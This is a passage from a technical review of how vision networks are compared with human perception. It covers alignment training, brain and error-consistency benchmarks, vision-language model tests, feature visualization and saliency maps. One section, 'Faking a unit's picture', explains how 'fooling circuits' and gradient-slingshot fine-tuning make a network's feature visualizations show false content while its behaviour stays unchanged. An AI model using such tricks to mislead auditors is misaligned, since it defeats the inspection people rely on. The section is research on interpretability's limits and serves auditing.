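On broadly different images, the ViT-B classifier matched the human answers 36% of the time before training, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. After training, every student matched the human answers more often than people matched each other, which is possible because the target was the majority answer and individuals often miss it. The students' uncertainty also became more human, as its correlation with the time people took to answer these triplets rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such training, did about as well as the better students did before training.

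The training also helped with ordinary tasks. When networks had to classify images after seeing one labeled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

It is harder to tell how much of this gain comes from the human judgments, because the students also learned from a large and capable teacher. A better test would compare them with students trained by the same teacher before it was adjusted. When an AligNet model and an unaligned baseline grouped images differently, every participant agreed with the AligNet model more often than with the baseline, which is good evidence that the training made the groupings more human-like. This doesn't show whether such groupings also make a network's individual features easier to understand.

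### Which parts of the image matter

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that networks used to become more similar to human and monkey vision as they became more accurate. On three benchmarks, that relationship has now leveled off or reversed.

Two of the benchmarks use recordings from the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the monkey brain that helps recognize objects. The first, Brain-Score, fits a network's activations to neurons' responses to some images and then predicts the same neurons' responses to other images. In the second, monkeys looked at different points of the same photograph, so a network has to predict how the response varies across the picture.

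The third benchmark compares networks with people. In a game called ClickMe, participants teach a virtual student to recognize objects by marking the parts of a photograph they find most informative. The game does not track eye movements, so the resulting maps show what people consider important, which may differ from where they look first. The maps are highly consistent from person to person, and the marked regions help people recognize objects more than merely conspicuous regions do. For a network, a program maps its estimate of how strongly each pixel influences the decision, and the benchmark score is the correlation between this map and the human one.

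On Brain-Score, networks matched neurons better as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, where they explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. More accurate networks matched them less well. Linsley and colleagues tested hundreds of networks for the second benchmark. Of these, 111 labeled ImageNet images as accurately as people, and four did better. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the neurons about as well as MobileNetV3 from 2019. On ClickMe, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 came closest to people, capturing about half of the variation in their maps. More accurate networks matched people less and often relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

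The trend lines follow the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy, so they don't describe the typical network. The ClickMe result also depends on how well the pixel maps reflect what the networks compute. If they are less reliable for the newest designs, part of the fall comes from the method. The neural recordings don't depend on pixel maps, and they show a similar reversal.

AligNet does not contradict these results, because it adds human answers to the training, whereas Linsley and colleagues describe what happened as developers made networks larger and more accurate. Linsley and colleagues have a comparable remedy, called harmonization, which trains a network to classify images and match the ClickMe maps at the same time. It made the networks' maps more like people's and also improved their match with monkey neurons. So far, training networks to be more like people has worked,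 while scale alone has stopped making them so. Each kind of similarity still needs its own test, because a network could group images as people do and still recognize a horse by the photographer's watermark.

### Whether models and people make the same mistakes

Two observers who are each right about 80 images out of 100 may fail on the same 20 or on different ones. Error consistency measures the overlap, corrected for chance:

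$$E = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{A - E}{1 - E}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the observers' accuracies, $E$ is the agreement expected by chance, and $A$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. In this example, $E$ is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the observers would share four errors by chance. If they share 12 of their 20 errors, they are both right on 72 images and both wrong on 12. $A$ is then 0.84, and $\kappa$ is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. A $\kappa$ of 0 means the errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they fall on the same images.

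Error consistency doesn't account for which wrong answer each observer gave. It also gives very accurate models low scores. A model that never errs agrees with a person exactly when the person is right, which is the rate of agreement expected by chance, so its $\kappa$ is 0. Reports of error consistency should therefore include accuracy.

### Image generators as classifiers

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, found unusually human errors in models that developers had built to generate pictures. To classify a picture with a diffusion model, they added noise to it and had the model remove the noise once for every candidate label, with prompts such as "A bad photo of a dog." The label that produced the closest reconstruction won:

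$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_y \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\, w_t \,\lVert x - \tilde{x}(x_t, y, t) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $x_t$ is the picture with random noise $\epsilon$ added at level $t$, $\tilde{x}$ is the reconstruction for label $y$, and $w_t$ is the weight given to noise level $t$.

The test used 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs. Ninety people had labeled the same images. On the cue-conflict pictures, Google's Imagen had a shape bias of 99% and Stable Diffusion had 93%. Parti, a generator that builds a picture piece by piece, had 92%, and people averaged 96%. Imagen's error consistency with people was 0.31, the highest of any model at the time, compared with 0.28 for CLIP.

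Jaini and colleagues also had generators redraw ambiguous pictures. Given the well-known duck-rabbit drawing, the generators produced a duck facing left when prompted for a duck and a rabbit facing right when prompted for a rabbit, which matches how people see the drawing. But the researchers showed only four pictures of this kind, and the duck-rabbit may well have been in the generators' training data.

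One possible explanation was that learning to generate images makes a model's vision more human. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simpler one for Imagen. It had received the pictures at 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. They gave an open version of CLIP similarly degraded pictures, without retraining it:

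| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| CLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| CLIP, pictures reduced to 64 by 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| CLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |

The people in these experiments saw each picture for a fifth of a second, too briefly to see much fine detail. The blur that worked best for CLIP closely matched measurements of what human vision picks up in that time. Part of the gain in $\kappa$ may be arithmetic, because the blur also lowered CLIP's accuracy to the human level, where higher values are possible. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, since Imagen had nearly the same accuracy but a lower $\kappa$.

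Low resolution doesn't explain the other generators' preference for shape. Stable Diffusion received images at 512 by 512 pixels and Parti at 256 by 256, and both still had a shape bias above 90%, but their error consistency (0.26 and 0.23) was no better than CLIP's. Shape bias also depends on the prompts. In Jaini and colleagues' own tests, CLIP's shape bias was 80% with the single prompt that the generators received, but 57% with the usual set of 80 prompts.

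These generators differ from classifiers in design, size and training data, so they are poor evidence about the effect of learning to generate. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept all of that fixed and varied only the training goal:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, c\, \mathcal{L}_G + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_D$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_G$ rewards a network for assigning high probability to realistic images, $\mathcal{L}_D$ rewards it for correct labels, and $c$ keeps the two on a similar scale. Networks trained with 11 values of $\alpha$, from 0 (labels only) to 1 (images only), were compared with people on six benchmarks, including error consistency, shape bias and the ClickMe maps. The networks that best matched people were always trained on a mixture of the two terms, often with $\alpha$ near 0.5.

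The clustering around the middle is better evidence that some generative training helps than the fact that the best network was always a mixture. If $\alpha$ made no difference, the best of the 11 networks would still be one of the nine mixtures on all six benchmarks with probability $(9/11)^6$, or about 30%. A network with $\alpha = 1$ also never learns which label goes with which image, so it is unlikely to do well on tests that require labels.

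### Current models and basic perception

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 23 commercial vision-language models in August 2026, along with 22 open models and image encoders. On 80 black silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than the ten people who had labeled them, who averaged 72% but had seen the silhouettes only briefly. Only four of the 34 also matched the error consistency between people, which was 0.49. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest consistency with people, at 0.59, while its successor, Opus 4.7, was more accurate but reached only 0.33. Such differences are uncertain with only 80 images, but they don't suggest that newer models automatically make more humanlike errors.

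The odd-one-out task was harder. On 500 triplets from THINGS, GPT-5.5 did best, choosing the most common human answer 56% of the time. When researchers repeat the test with people, the most common answer stays the same in about 86% of cases. Always choosing the first image would score 39%, and none of the seven small open models beat that. These scores are not comparable with the teacher's 61.7%, which counts matches with individual answers. One of the small models, LLaVA-1.5, uses a CLIP encoder and scored 32%, while a CLIP encoder alone scored 50% when a program read the answer from its embeddings. Apparently, a model's written answer doesn't reflect everything its encoder captures.

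Other tests from 2026 ask questions with a single correct answer that people find easy.

| Test | Date | Leading model tested | Model's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% | 94.1% (adults) |
| ActiveVision | July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 96.1% |
| HumanSightBench | November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 65.6% | All three annotators correct on every question, by design |

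Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, designed ActiveVision around tasks that require looking at an image repeatedly, such as counting the closed loops in a tangle of rope or following one rope through many crossings. A program draws each puzzle, so the answer is known exactly, and an image generator makes it look like a photograph. Three people got 96.1% of the 85 puzzles right, which suggests that the generator spoiled few of them. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task, and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5% overall. When models had to list the points along a path, they usually lost the path within the first one or two steps. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting lifted its score only from 2.4% to 10.6% and made each question nearly 100 times as expensive.

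Writing image-analysis code helped the models more. Claude Fable 5 reached 50.6% this way, but it took about 14 minutes per puzzle, compared with half a minute for people. The code often failed on realistic textures, and the models failed to detect the errors. In one maze, the code labeled a shadowed hedge as a path, and the model accepted a route that ran through the hedge.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is newer and broader, with 2,876 short questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.6%, with a question counted as solved if any of three attempts was right. On the same questions, the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.2%. The difference was especially large for tracing lines (84% against 28%), so the ActiveVision results from July may already understate what the best models can do. Counting remained the weakest skill, at 27.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Asked how many rings matched a certain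 color, it answered 56, 78 and 121 in three attempts; the correct number was 106. In another picture, it read the misspelled word "cirto" in a shouting character's speech bubble as "grito," Spanish for "shout," all three times.

The overall score doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Su and colleagues kept only questions that all three annotators had answered correctly, then removed those that were too easy for models, and both steps widen the gap between people and models. The annotators could also zoom into the original pictures, while some models received resized versions. None of the eight models tested came from Anthropic or Google.

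How a picture reaches a model can greatly affect the model's accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did worse than six-year-olds on the 388 questions in *BabyVision*. *ResVision* (November 2026) reported results for four models on the same questions with a different way of resizing and inspecting the pictures. Average accuracy, weighted by the number of questions of each type, rose from about 44% to 72%. The gain was largest for fine visual distinctions (42% to 78%) and smallest for following lines and paths (40% to 51%). Before blaming a model's vision for a wrong answer, an investigator should check what resolution the model received and repeat the question with the relevant part enlarged.

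## Making a picture of what part of a network responds to

Labels, groupings and errors mostly show how a network behaves as a whole. To find out what one part of it responds to, researchers often construct an image that activates that part as strongly as possible. This technique, called feature visualization, produces pictures in which eyes, fur or wheels emerge from swirls of color. These pictures are less direct evidence of what a network has learned than they seem. Much of how they look depends on choices made by the person who runs the program, and in the network researchers have checked most closely, they activate most layers quite differently from how photographs do.

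### Climbing from noise

If $a(x)$ is the activation of a chosen unit for picture $x$, feature visualization looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x)$$

No program can try every possible picture, so it improves one picture in small steps. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes each step as

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

The fraction is the gradient. For every pixel value, it gives how much the activation would rise if that value rose slightly, and $\eta$ sets the step size. As in the search for metamers, the program starts from random noise and keeps the network's weights fixed, but here it raises a chosen activation instead of matching a whole layer. The target can be a single unit, a channel (all the units in a CNN layer that share a filter) or the score for a category. The search often takes thousands of steps.

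In *Feature Visualization*, the article that made the technique popular, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) got better pictures by maximizing a category's score than by maximizing the network's confidence in that category. Confidence in "dog" also rises when every other score falls, so a program that maximizes confidence may mainly remove evidence of other things.

In this plain form, the procedure usually produces fine-grained noise. It adjusts each pixel separately, and nothing in $a(x)$ rewards neighboring pixels for forming an edge or a surface. Thousands of tiny changes add up to a large activation, as they do in adversarial examples. Olah and colleagues point out a second cause, which is that many CNNs skip positions as they shrink the image from layer to layer. This makes the gradient stronger at some pixels than at their neighbors and leaves a checkerboard pattern. They say they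 don't fully understand why the patterns form.

### What each remedy adds

One remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the picture slightly and at random before each step. Stripes one pixel wide turn into their negative when they move sideways by one pixel, so steps that strengthen them in one position weaken them in the next. A wave 64 pixels long hardly changes under the same shift, so the steps don't cancel it out.

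Another remedy subtracts a penalty for roughness. *SALVE* (2025), which makes pictures of sparse autoencoder features instead of single units, combines the activation with two penalties:

$$a(x) - \lambda_1 \lVert x \rVert^2 - \lambda_2\, \mathrm{TV}(x)$$

The first penalty discourages extreme pixel values. The second, total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. A row of eight pixels that alternates between 0 and 1 has a total variation of 7, while a row with four zeros followed by four ones has a total variation of 1. The penalty therefore removes checkerboards much faster than single edges, but it also removes real fine detail, such as fur or gravel. Blurring the picture at every step has a similar effect.

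Olah and colleagues relied mainly on a third method. They described the picture as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels, and scaled the waves and colors to match the statistics of photographs. This changes which of many good pictures the program reaches first, but not which picture produces the highest activation.

The strongest remedy is to adjust a generator's inputs instead of the pixels, as Reznik and colleagues did with BigGAN, so that the result resembles the photographs the generator was trained on. If the unit responds only to a dog's ear, the generator may add the rest of the dog.

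| Remedy | What it brings in from outside the network |
|---|---|
| Random shifts, rotations and scaling | The assumption that exact position, angle and size don't matter |
| Blur or a roughness penalty | The assumption that neighboring pixels are alike |
| Waves scaled like those in photographs | The typical coarseness and colors of photographs |
| A generator | Whatever the generator learned about how objects look |

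Researchers call such additions priors. Even with a fairly weak prior, a picture can be misread. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in GoogLeNet whose picture showed eyes and downward curves, as if it responded to the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several pictures at once, with a reward for differences among them. Some had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but all had the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit were also consistent with a response to fur texture, and one of them showed a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. However, rewarding variety can also add eyes and other details unrelated to the unit.

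### The argument that legibility costs fidelity

In 2020, Fabian Offert and Peter Bell turned this technical difficulty into a general argument about machine vision. They argued that a network has built-in tendencies, which they call its perceptual topology, that determine how it can represent the visual world. They call the gap between this topology and what people reasonably expect of it *perceptual bias*. Better data alone would not close this gap, but Offert and Bell observed that critics of image models concentrate on biased datasets and hope to fix them with more varied photographs.

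They find two forms of perceptual bias in feature visualizations. The first is syntactic, meaning that it affects visible structure. Without a prior, the picture has no lines, surfaces or figures, which they connect with CNNs' bias toward texture. The second is semantic, because people take an object to be one connected thing, while a CNN spreads its aspects over many units and reuses those units for other objects. Roughness penalties can therefore give a picture structure but still leave it jumbled. A recognizable object requires a prior that already contains objects, such as a generator.

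Every such addition makes the picture easier to read but less faithful to what the network represents. Offert and Bell conclude that a picture's legibility is inversely proportional to its fidelity. On this view, a legible feature visualization is an illustration that people have built using the network, rather than a trace of the network in the way that a photograph is a trace of light. They call it a technical metapicture, borrowing the image theorist W. J. T. Mitchell's word for pictures about picturing. The noisy and legible versions are then most informative together, because the work needed to get from one to the other indicates how far the network is from human perception.

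### People behind fences, deserts in sunglasses

Offert and Bell still used the technique to look for oddities in ImageNet. They made pictures for the categories of InceptionV3, a CNN trained on that collection, and picked out the ones with surprising content.

The picture for "fence" seemed to contain people as well as wire mesh. Offert and Bell went through the category's 1,300 photographs and found a few showing people confined behind fences. They inferred that a person behind a fence raises the classifier's score for "fence". They also gave Google's image search one of these photographs, in which the person was much more prominent than the fence, and it returned the Wikipedia article on chain-link fencing. They consider a connection with ImageNet likely but impossible to verify. The search result is weak evidence, since the photograph did show a fence. The inference about the classifier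 is plausible, but they didn't test it by covering the people and measuring the score.

The picture for "sunglass" mixed glasses with parts of faces and, in the lenses, what looked like a desert. The photographs in the dataset explained most of this, since many were close-ups in which the lenses reflected the surroundings or the photographer. The reflected landscapes were real, but Offert and Bell had imagined the desert. They report the error as an example of how much viewers read into such pictures. It also shows that checking the dataset can correct part of an interpretation without overturning the rest.

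### Networks whose pictures need little help

A picture made without priors can still be legible, as Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They ran the plain procedure on the layer just before the category scores in two versions of ResNet-50. The ordinary version produced abstract patterns or pictures that barely differed from the starting image, while the adversarially trained version produced recognizable features, such as stripes or red limbs. The same unit produced the same kind of content from different starting images, and the test photographs that activated it most strongly also contained that content. Most of the experiments used nine broad categories, but the results on full ImageNet were similar.

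*Feature Purification* (2020) offers an explanation. During ordinary training, units pick up dense mixtures of many weak patterns that mean nothing to people. Adversarial training removes these mixtures, so following the gradient produces an image closer to a real one.

So the severity of the trade-off depends on the network. Offert and Bell could reply that the prior has only moved from the visualization program into the network. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a way to put a human prior into the network, since people choose which changes it must learn to ignore. The reply is right about where the legibility comes from, but moving the prior changes what the picture is evidence of. In the visualization program, the prior affects only the picture, but once it is in the weights it affects how the network processes every photograph, so a picture that reflects it is faithful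 to that network.

Retraining a network to be robust is little help to someone who has to examine a model already in use, because a legible picture from the robust network doesn't describe the ordinary one that a company deployed. Offert and Bell set retraining aside for that reason.

### Whether the noise is more faithful

A weaker point in the argument is the assumption that the illegible picture is the closest view of what a unit has learned. The picture is faithful in that it strongly activates the unit. But most people who ask what a unit responds to want to know how it responds to photographs, and an image can strongly activate a unit in a way that no photograph does.

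Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, devised a check for this. They used category scores in GoogLeNet, where the correct answer is known in advance: the score for "cat" should respond to cats. If a picture made for "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units on its way through the layers as photographs of cats do. For each layer, they calculated three rank correlations between lists of activations, and the result amounts to

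$$S = \frac{r_{\text{picture}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{same}}$ compares photographs from one category, $r_{\text{different}}$ compares photographs from different categories, and $r_{\text{picture}}$ compares the synthetic pictures with photographs of the category they are meant to show. If the three values were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.32, $S$ would be 0.1. An $S$ of 1 means that a synthetic cat resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble one another, and an $S$ of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph from another category, such as pizza, does.

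$S$ was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain this, because photographs from a collection with no ImageNet categories still resembled others of their own kind much more than the synthetic pictures resembled photographs. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images.

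That is a strong conclusion to draw from one network, one visualization method and ten categories. The correlation also compares activations position by position, so some of the mismatch may come from layout. A synthetic picture often repeats its motif across the whole image, while a photograph has one cat near the middle. Still, many of the best-known examples of "object parts" in feature visualizations come from the middle layers, and a good picture of a cat should match photographs of cats there.

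The pictures in this test had priors of the kind Olah and colleagues used, so the result doesn't directly measure plain noise. It does show that a picture can be both hard to read and unrepresentative of how the network handles photographs. The noise may still be meaningful, since the experiment with mislabeled dogs and ships showed that faint, illegible patterns can carry real information about a category. We can't tell by looking whether a particular noisy picture contains such a pattern or a quirk of one network, so we need the tests on adversarial examples.

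### Faking a unit's picture

Because synthetic pictures and photographs differ so much, someone can build a network that treats them differently on purpose. Geirhos and colleagues did this with a "fooling circuit." Suppose that unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to donuts. They added a small classifier, $E$, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture, and three further units:

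$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C$$

The constant $k$ is larger than any activation of $D$ or $F$. For example, if $k = 100$, $D = 3$ and $F = 5$, then a photograph gives $B = 0$ and $C = 5$, so $A$ copies the feather unit. A synthetic picture gives $B = 3$ and $C = 0$, so $A$ copies the donut unit. Visualizing $A$ therefore produces a donut, even though $A$ responds to feathers in photographs. The trick works from the first step because visualization starts from random noise, which looks nothing like a photograph.

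The classifier was right 99.49% of the time. With such circuits on all 1,000 category scores of GoogLeNet, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, while the visualization for every category showed another category's picture. Replacing the donut unit with a fixed pattern turned the visualization into the *Mona Lisa*. A second method, which needed no classifier, added units that stay inactive until an activation exceeds the range produced by photographs, as regularly happens during feature visualization. All 512 channels in a layer of ResNet-50 then gave nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy. Both methods also worked on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, so even legible visualizations can be manipulated.

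An inspector who knows about one of these tricks could probably detect it. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) presents a method that is harder to detect. It changes one feature's picture by training the network further, with a second training goal that keeps the rest of the network's behavior close to the original. Most developers have no reason to do any of this, but an auditor who receives a model from a company with something to hide shouldn't accept feature visualizations as proof of what the model's units do.

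### What the maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to honest networks. Feature visualization at its best finds the picture with the highest activation, and a second run can find the one with the lowest. Neither has to determine what happens in between. Imagine two units that respond only to brightness $x$, from 0 to 1:

$$a_1(x) = x^{0.1}, \qquad a_2(x) = x^{10}$$

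Both activate least for black and most for white, so their visualizations are identical. For medium gray ($x = 0.5$), the first has an activation of 0.93 and the second 0.001.

By the general theorem, for almost any unit there is another that has the same highest and lowest pictures but whose activations nobody could reliably predict from them. In the worst case, no method of reading the pictures does better than always guessing the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation. This remains true if the unit belongs to a trained neural network, or if its activation never falls as the inputs rise. The pictures guarantee much better predictions only under assumptions that no useful image network meets, such as the activation depending linearly on a single number.

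This worst-case result doesn't establish how often trained networks contain such misleading units, and people do predict activations from these pictures fairly well. It would also apply to a handful of the most activating photographs, since they too show only what activates the unit strongly. To learn what a unit does at ordinary activations, an investigator has to look at images that produce them.

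### Photographs as the competing explanation

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how much the pictures help people. Participants studied reference images for a channel in GoogLeNet, either synthetic pictures or ImageNet photographs. They then saw two new photographs and tried to choose the one that strongly activated the channel. People who saw no references scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

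| Reference images | Photographs | Synthetic pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
| The same, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
| One strongly activating | 73% | 65% |

With photographs, people were also 3.7 seconds faster on correct answers and more confident. The first experiment had 10 participants and the second 23. Experts did no better than other people, and channels picked for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than random ones. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found the same advantage for photographs in every network tested. Synthetic pictures were considerably more helpful for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one, but photographs still helped far more.

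The comparison favors photographs, since the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues answer that people mostly want explanations for natural images, which is fair for everyday use. A more serious problem is that their test can't separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. If a unit responds to grass and the reference photographs all show cows on grass, a participant who thinks it responds to cows will usually still choose correctly. Olah and colleagues had recommended synthetic pictures for this reason, because the program adjusts the picture only to raise the activation and so has no need to add a cow that doesn't raise it.

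*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a stricter test of whether this advantage of synthetic pictures helps people in practice. Participants see the same photograph twice, with a square covering a different part each time, and judge which version activates the unit more. To answer, they need to know which part of the photograph matters. Zimmermann and colleagues, who introduced the design in 2021, found no evidence that synthetic pictures made with a widely used visualization method gave people a better causal understanding than simpler alternatives did.

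Some early features in a vision transformer respond to a single patch, so a viewer shown a whole photograph has to guess which part activated the feature. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) therefore shows only the patches that activate a feature most.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods try to keep synthetic pictures closer to photographs without using a generator. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a picture until its activations have a similar distribution to those of reference photographs, instead of maximizing the activation. The program records how strongly each channel responds across the image in several layers. To compare two distributions, it sorts both lists of activations and matches the highest with the highest, the second with the second, and so on. For example, a photograph of a bird with one beak has only a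 few high activations in a beak channel. A picture with forty beaks would have too many, so the program would remove most of the beaks. For units inside the network, the method also gives less weight to activations that contribute little to the chosen unit, such as those for the grass behind an animal.

The table shows how often the visualized network and CLIP each assigned a picture to the ImageNet category it was made for.

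| Source of the picture | ResNet-50 | CLIP, on ResNet-50's pictures | ViT-L/16 | CLIP, on ViT-L/16's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Olah and colleagues | 21% | 7% | 25% | 2% |
| MACO (2023) | 29% | 13% | 44% | 4% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% | 99.8% | 68% |
| Photographs | – | 69% | – | 65% |

MACO keeps the strength of each wave at its typical value in photographs and changes only how the waves line up. The two older methods are designed to raise a category's score, yet, surprisingly, ResNet-50 usually gave their finished pictures some other label. VITAL's pictures were easier for both the network and CLIP to recognize, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that legibility and fidelity are inversely proportional. Participants in a 58-person study also described VITAL's pictures more accurately than those from the other methods.

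But the references for a category are photographs of that category, so their statistics could make a picture look like a candle even if the network relied on something else that appears with candles. Because the method is designed to imitate the activations of photographs, a good result on the check by Geirhos and colleagues would now be weaker evidence. Görgün and colleagues found that important units for "pineapple" gave pictures of mixed fruit, and noted that many of the training photographs show groups of fruit. As with the fence, the picture revealed a fact about the dataset. Whether the other fruit changes the label still has to be tested.

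Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the trade-off into a formula. Instead of one best picture, they look for a whole range of pictures that stays as close as possible to natural images while the average activation reaches a chosen level. If $p(x)$ is the probability of picture $x$ among natural images, the solution is

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)}}{Z}$$

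where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta = 0$, the result is ordinary images. With $\beta = 1$, an image with an activation of 3 becomes about 20 times as common, relative to one with an activation of 0, as it is in nature. Raising $\beta$ further favors activation over naturalness, so the compromise that other methods hide in their settings becomes a single number that a report can state.

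According to the analysis, the usual way of selecting photographs, with a strict cutoff, also tends to admit many images that barely pass, and a small change in the cutoff can swap many of them for others. In a simple artificial example, a cutoff moved the selection further from the natural distribution than the formula did at the same average activation (0.62 against 0.51, on a scale from 0 to 1). For real images, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model to sample from the formula, and they apply this method to features of DINOv3, a vision model from Meta. The diffusion model approximates $p(x)$, so its biases can affect the pictures, just as a GAN's could. In their framework, "faithful" means only that the pictures activate the feature, which doesn't show that the network depends on it.

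### Using these pictures as evidence

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. A picture should appear next to photographs that activate the same unit, with the responsible patches marked. The photographs should include some that activate the unit moderately, as well as those that activate it most strongly. If the picture looks like dogs' heads but a photograph of a spoon moderately activates the unit, "dogs' heads" is too narrow a description of what the unit responds to.

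A report should also state the priors and when each run stopped. Offert and Bell give their priors in full: random shifts of 32 pixels, a smoothing filter every 20 steps, and 2,000 steps at each of three image sizes. For one set of illustrations, Geirhos and colleagues stopped some runs after 6 steps and others after 512, depending on what looked best, and they remark that no principled rule exists. Repeating the process with different starting noise and at least one different kind of prior also helps. For example, content that appears only with a generator probably comes from the generator. The report should also say how many pictures the investigator looked through, because among 1,000 categories a few will suggest something striking by accident.

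Any interpretation of the picture then needs to be checked against the dataset, preferably by someone who hasn't seen the picture and so won't look for what it seems to show. In the fence example, that person would count how many photographs in the category show people and compare the share with that in similar categories, such as gates and walls. If people are unusually common, they can then cover the people in the photographs and measure how far the score for "fence" falls. If it falls no further than when they cover an equally large piece of background, the people are a peculiarity of the dataset that the classifier may not use.

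## Marking the pixels that drove a decision

Someone had to notice the people behind the fence before testing whether they mattered, but a saliency map can be made without a prior suspicion. It is a heat map that scores every part of one picture by its estimated influence on a model's output. The common methods measure something other than which pixels mattered, even though their maps seem to show this directly. Some of them produce convincing maps even for networks with random weights.

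### Four ways to make a map

The simplest method is the plain gradient, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used to map a given picture for a given category. If $f(x)$ is the category's score for picture $x$, the value for pixel $i$ is

$$G_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This method displays a gradient as a map, whereas feature visualization uses one to change the picture. The map shows which pixels would change the score most if they changed very slightly.

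Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the gradient at a late layer of a CNN instead of at the pixels. The method first averages the gradient over all $Z$ positions of each filter's activation map $A^k$, which gives filter $k$ a weight for category $c$, and then adds up the weighted maps:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

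The result is a coarse map of where the network detected patterns that raise the category's score. In AlexNet and VGG-16, the map has 14 by 14 cells, each covering about 16 by 16 pixels of the image.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compares the picture with a baseline $x'$, often a black image. The program fades from the baseline to the picture in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way:

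$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The values for all pixels add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. The map therefore assigns each pixel a share of the difference in score between the baseline and this picture.

The fourth method needs no access to the network's insides. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hid random parts of a picture and recorded the network's confidence each time. A pixel's value is the average confidence when that pixel stays visible:

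$$S(i) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, f(x \odot M) \mid M_i = 1 \,\big]$$

Here $M$ is a random mask and $\odot$ multiplies each pixel by its mask value, so a hidden pixel turns black. Masking pixels individually could act like adversarial noise, so the program draws a 7 by 7 grid of random cells, enlarges it with soft edges and shifts it at random. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per picture for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. In one photograph of sheep, ResNet-50 also detected a cow, and the map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep.

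### Two pixels, several answers

A picture with only two pixels is enough to show how the methods differ. Suppose that the score is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$$

so that one fully bright pixel is enough for the maximum score. In the picture $(1, 1)$ both pixels are bright.

The gradient is 0 for both pixels, because their sum is 2 and dimming either one slightly leaves the score at 1. But the score would drop to 0 if both pixels went dark. This is called saturation, and it can also happen in real networks when there is more than enough evidence for a label.

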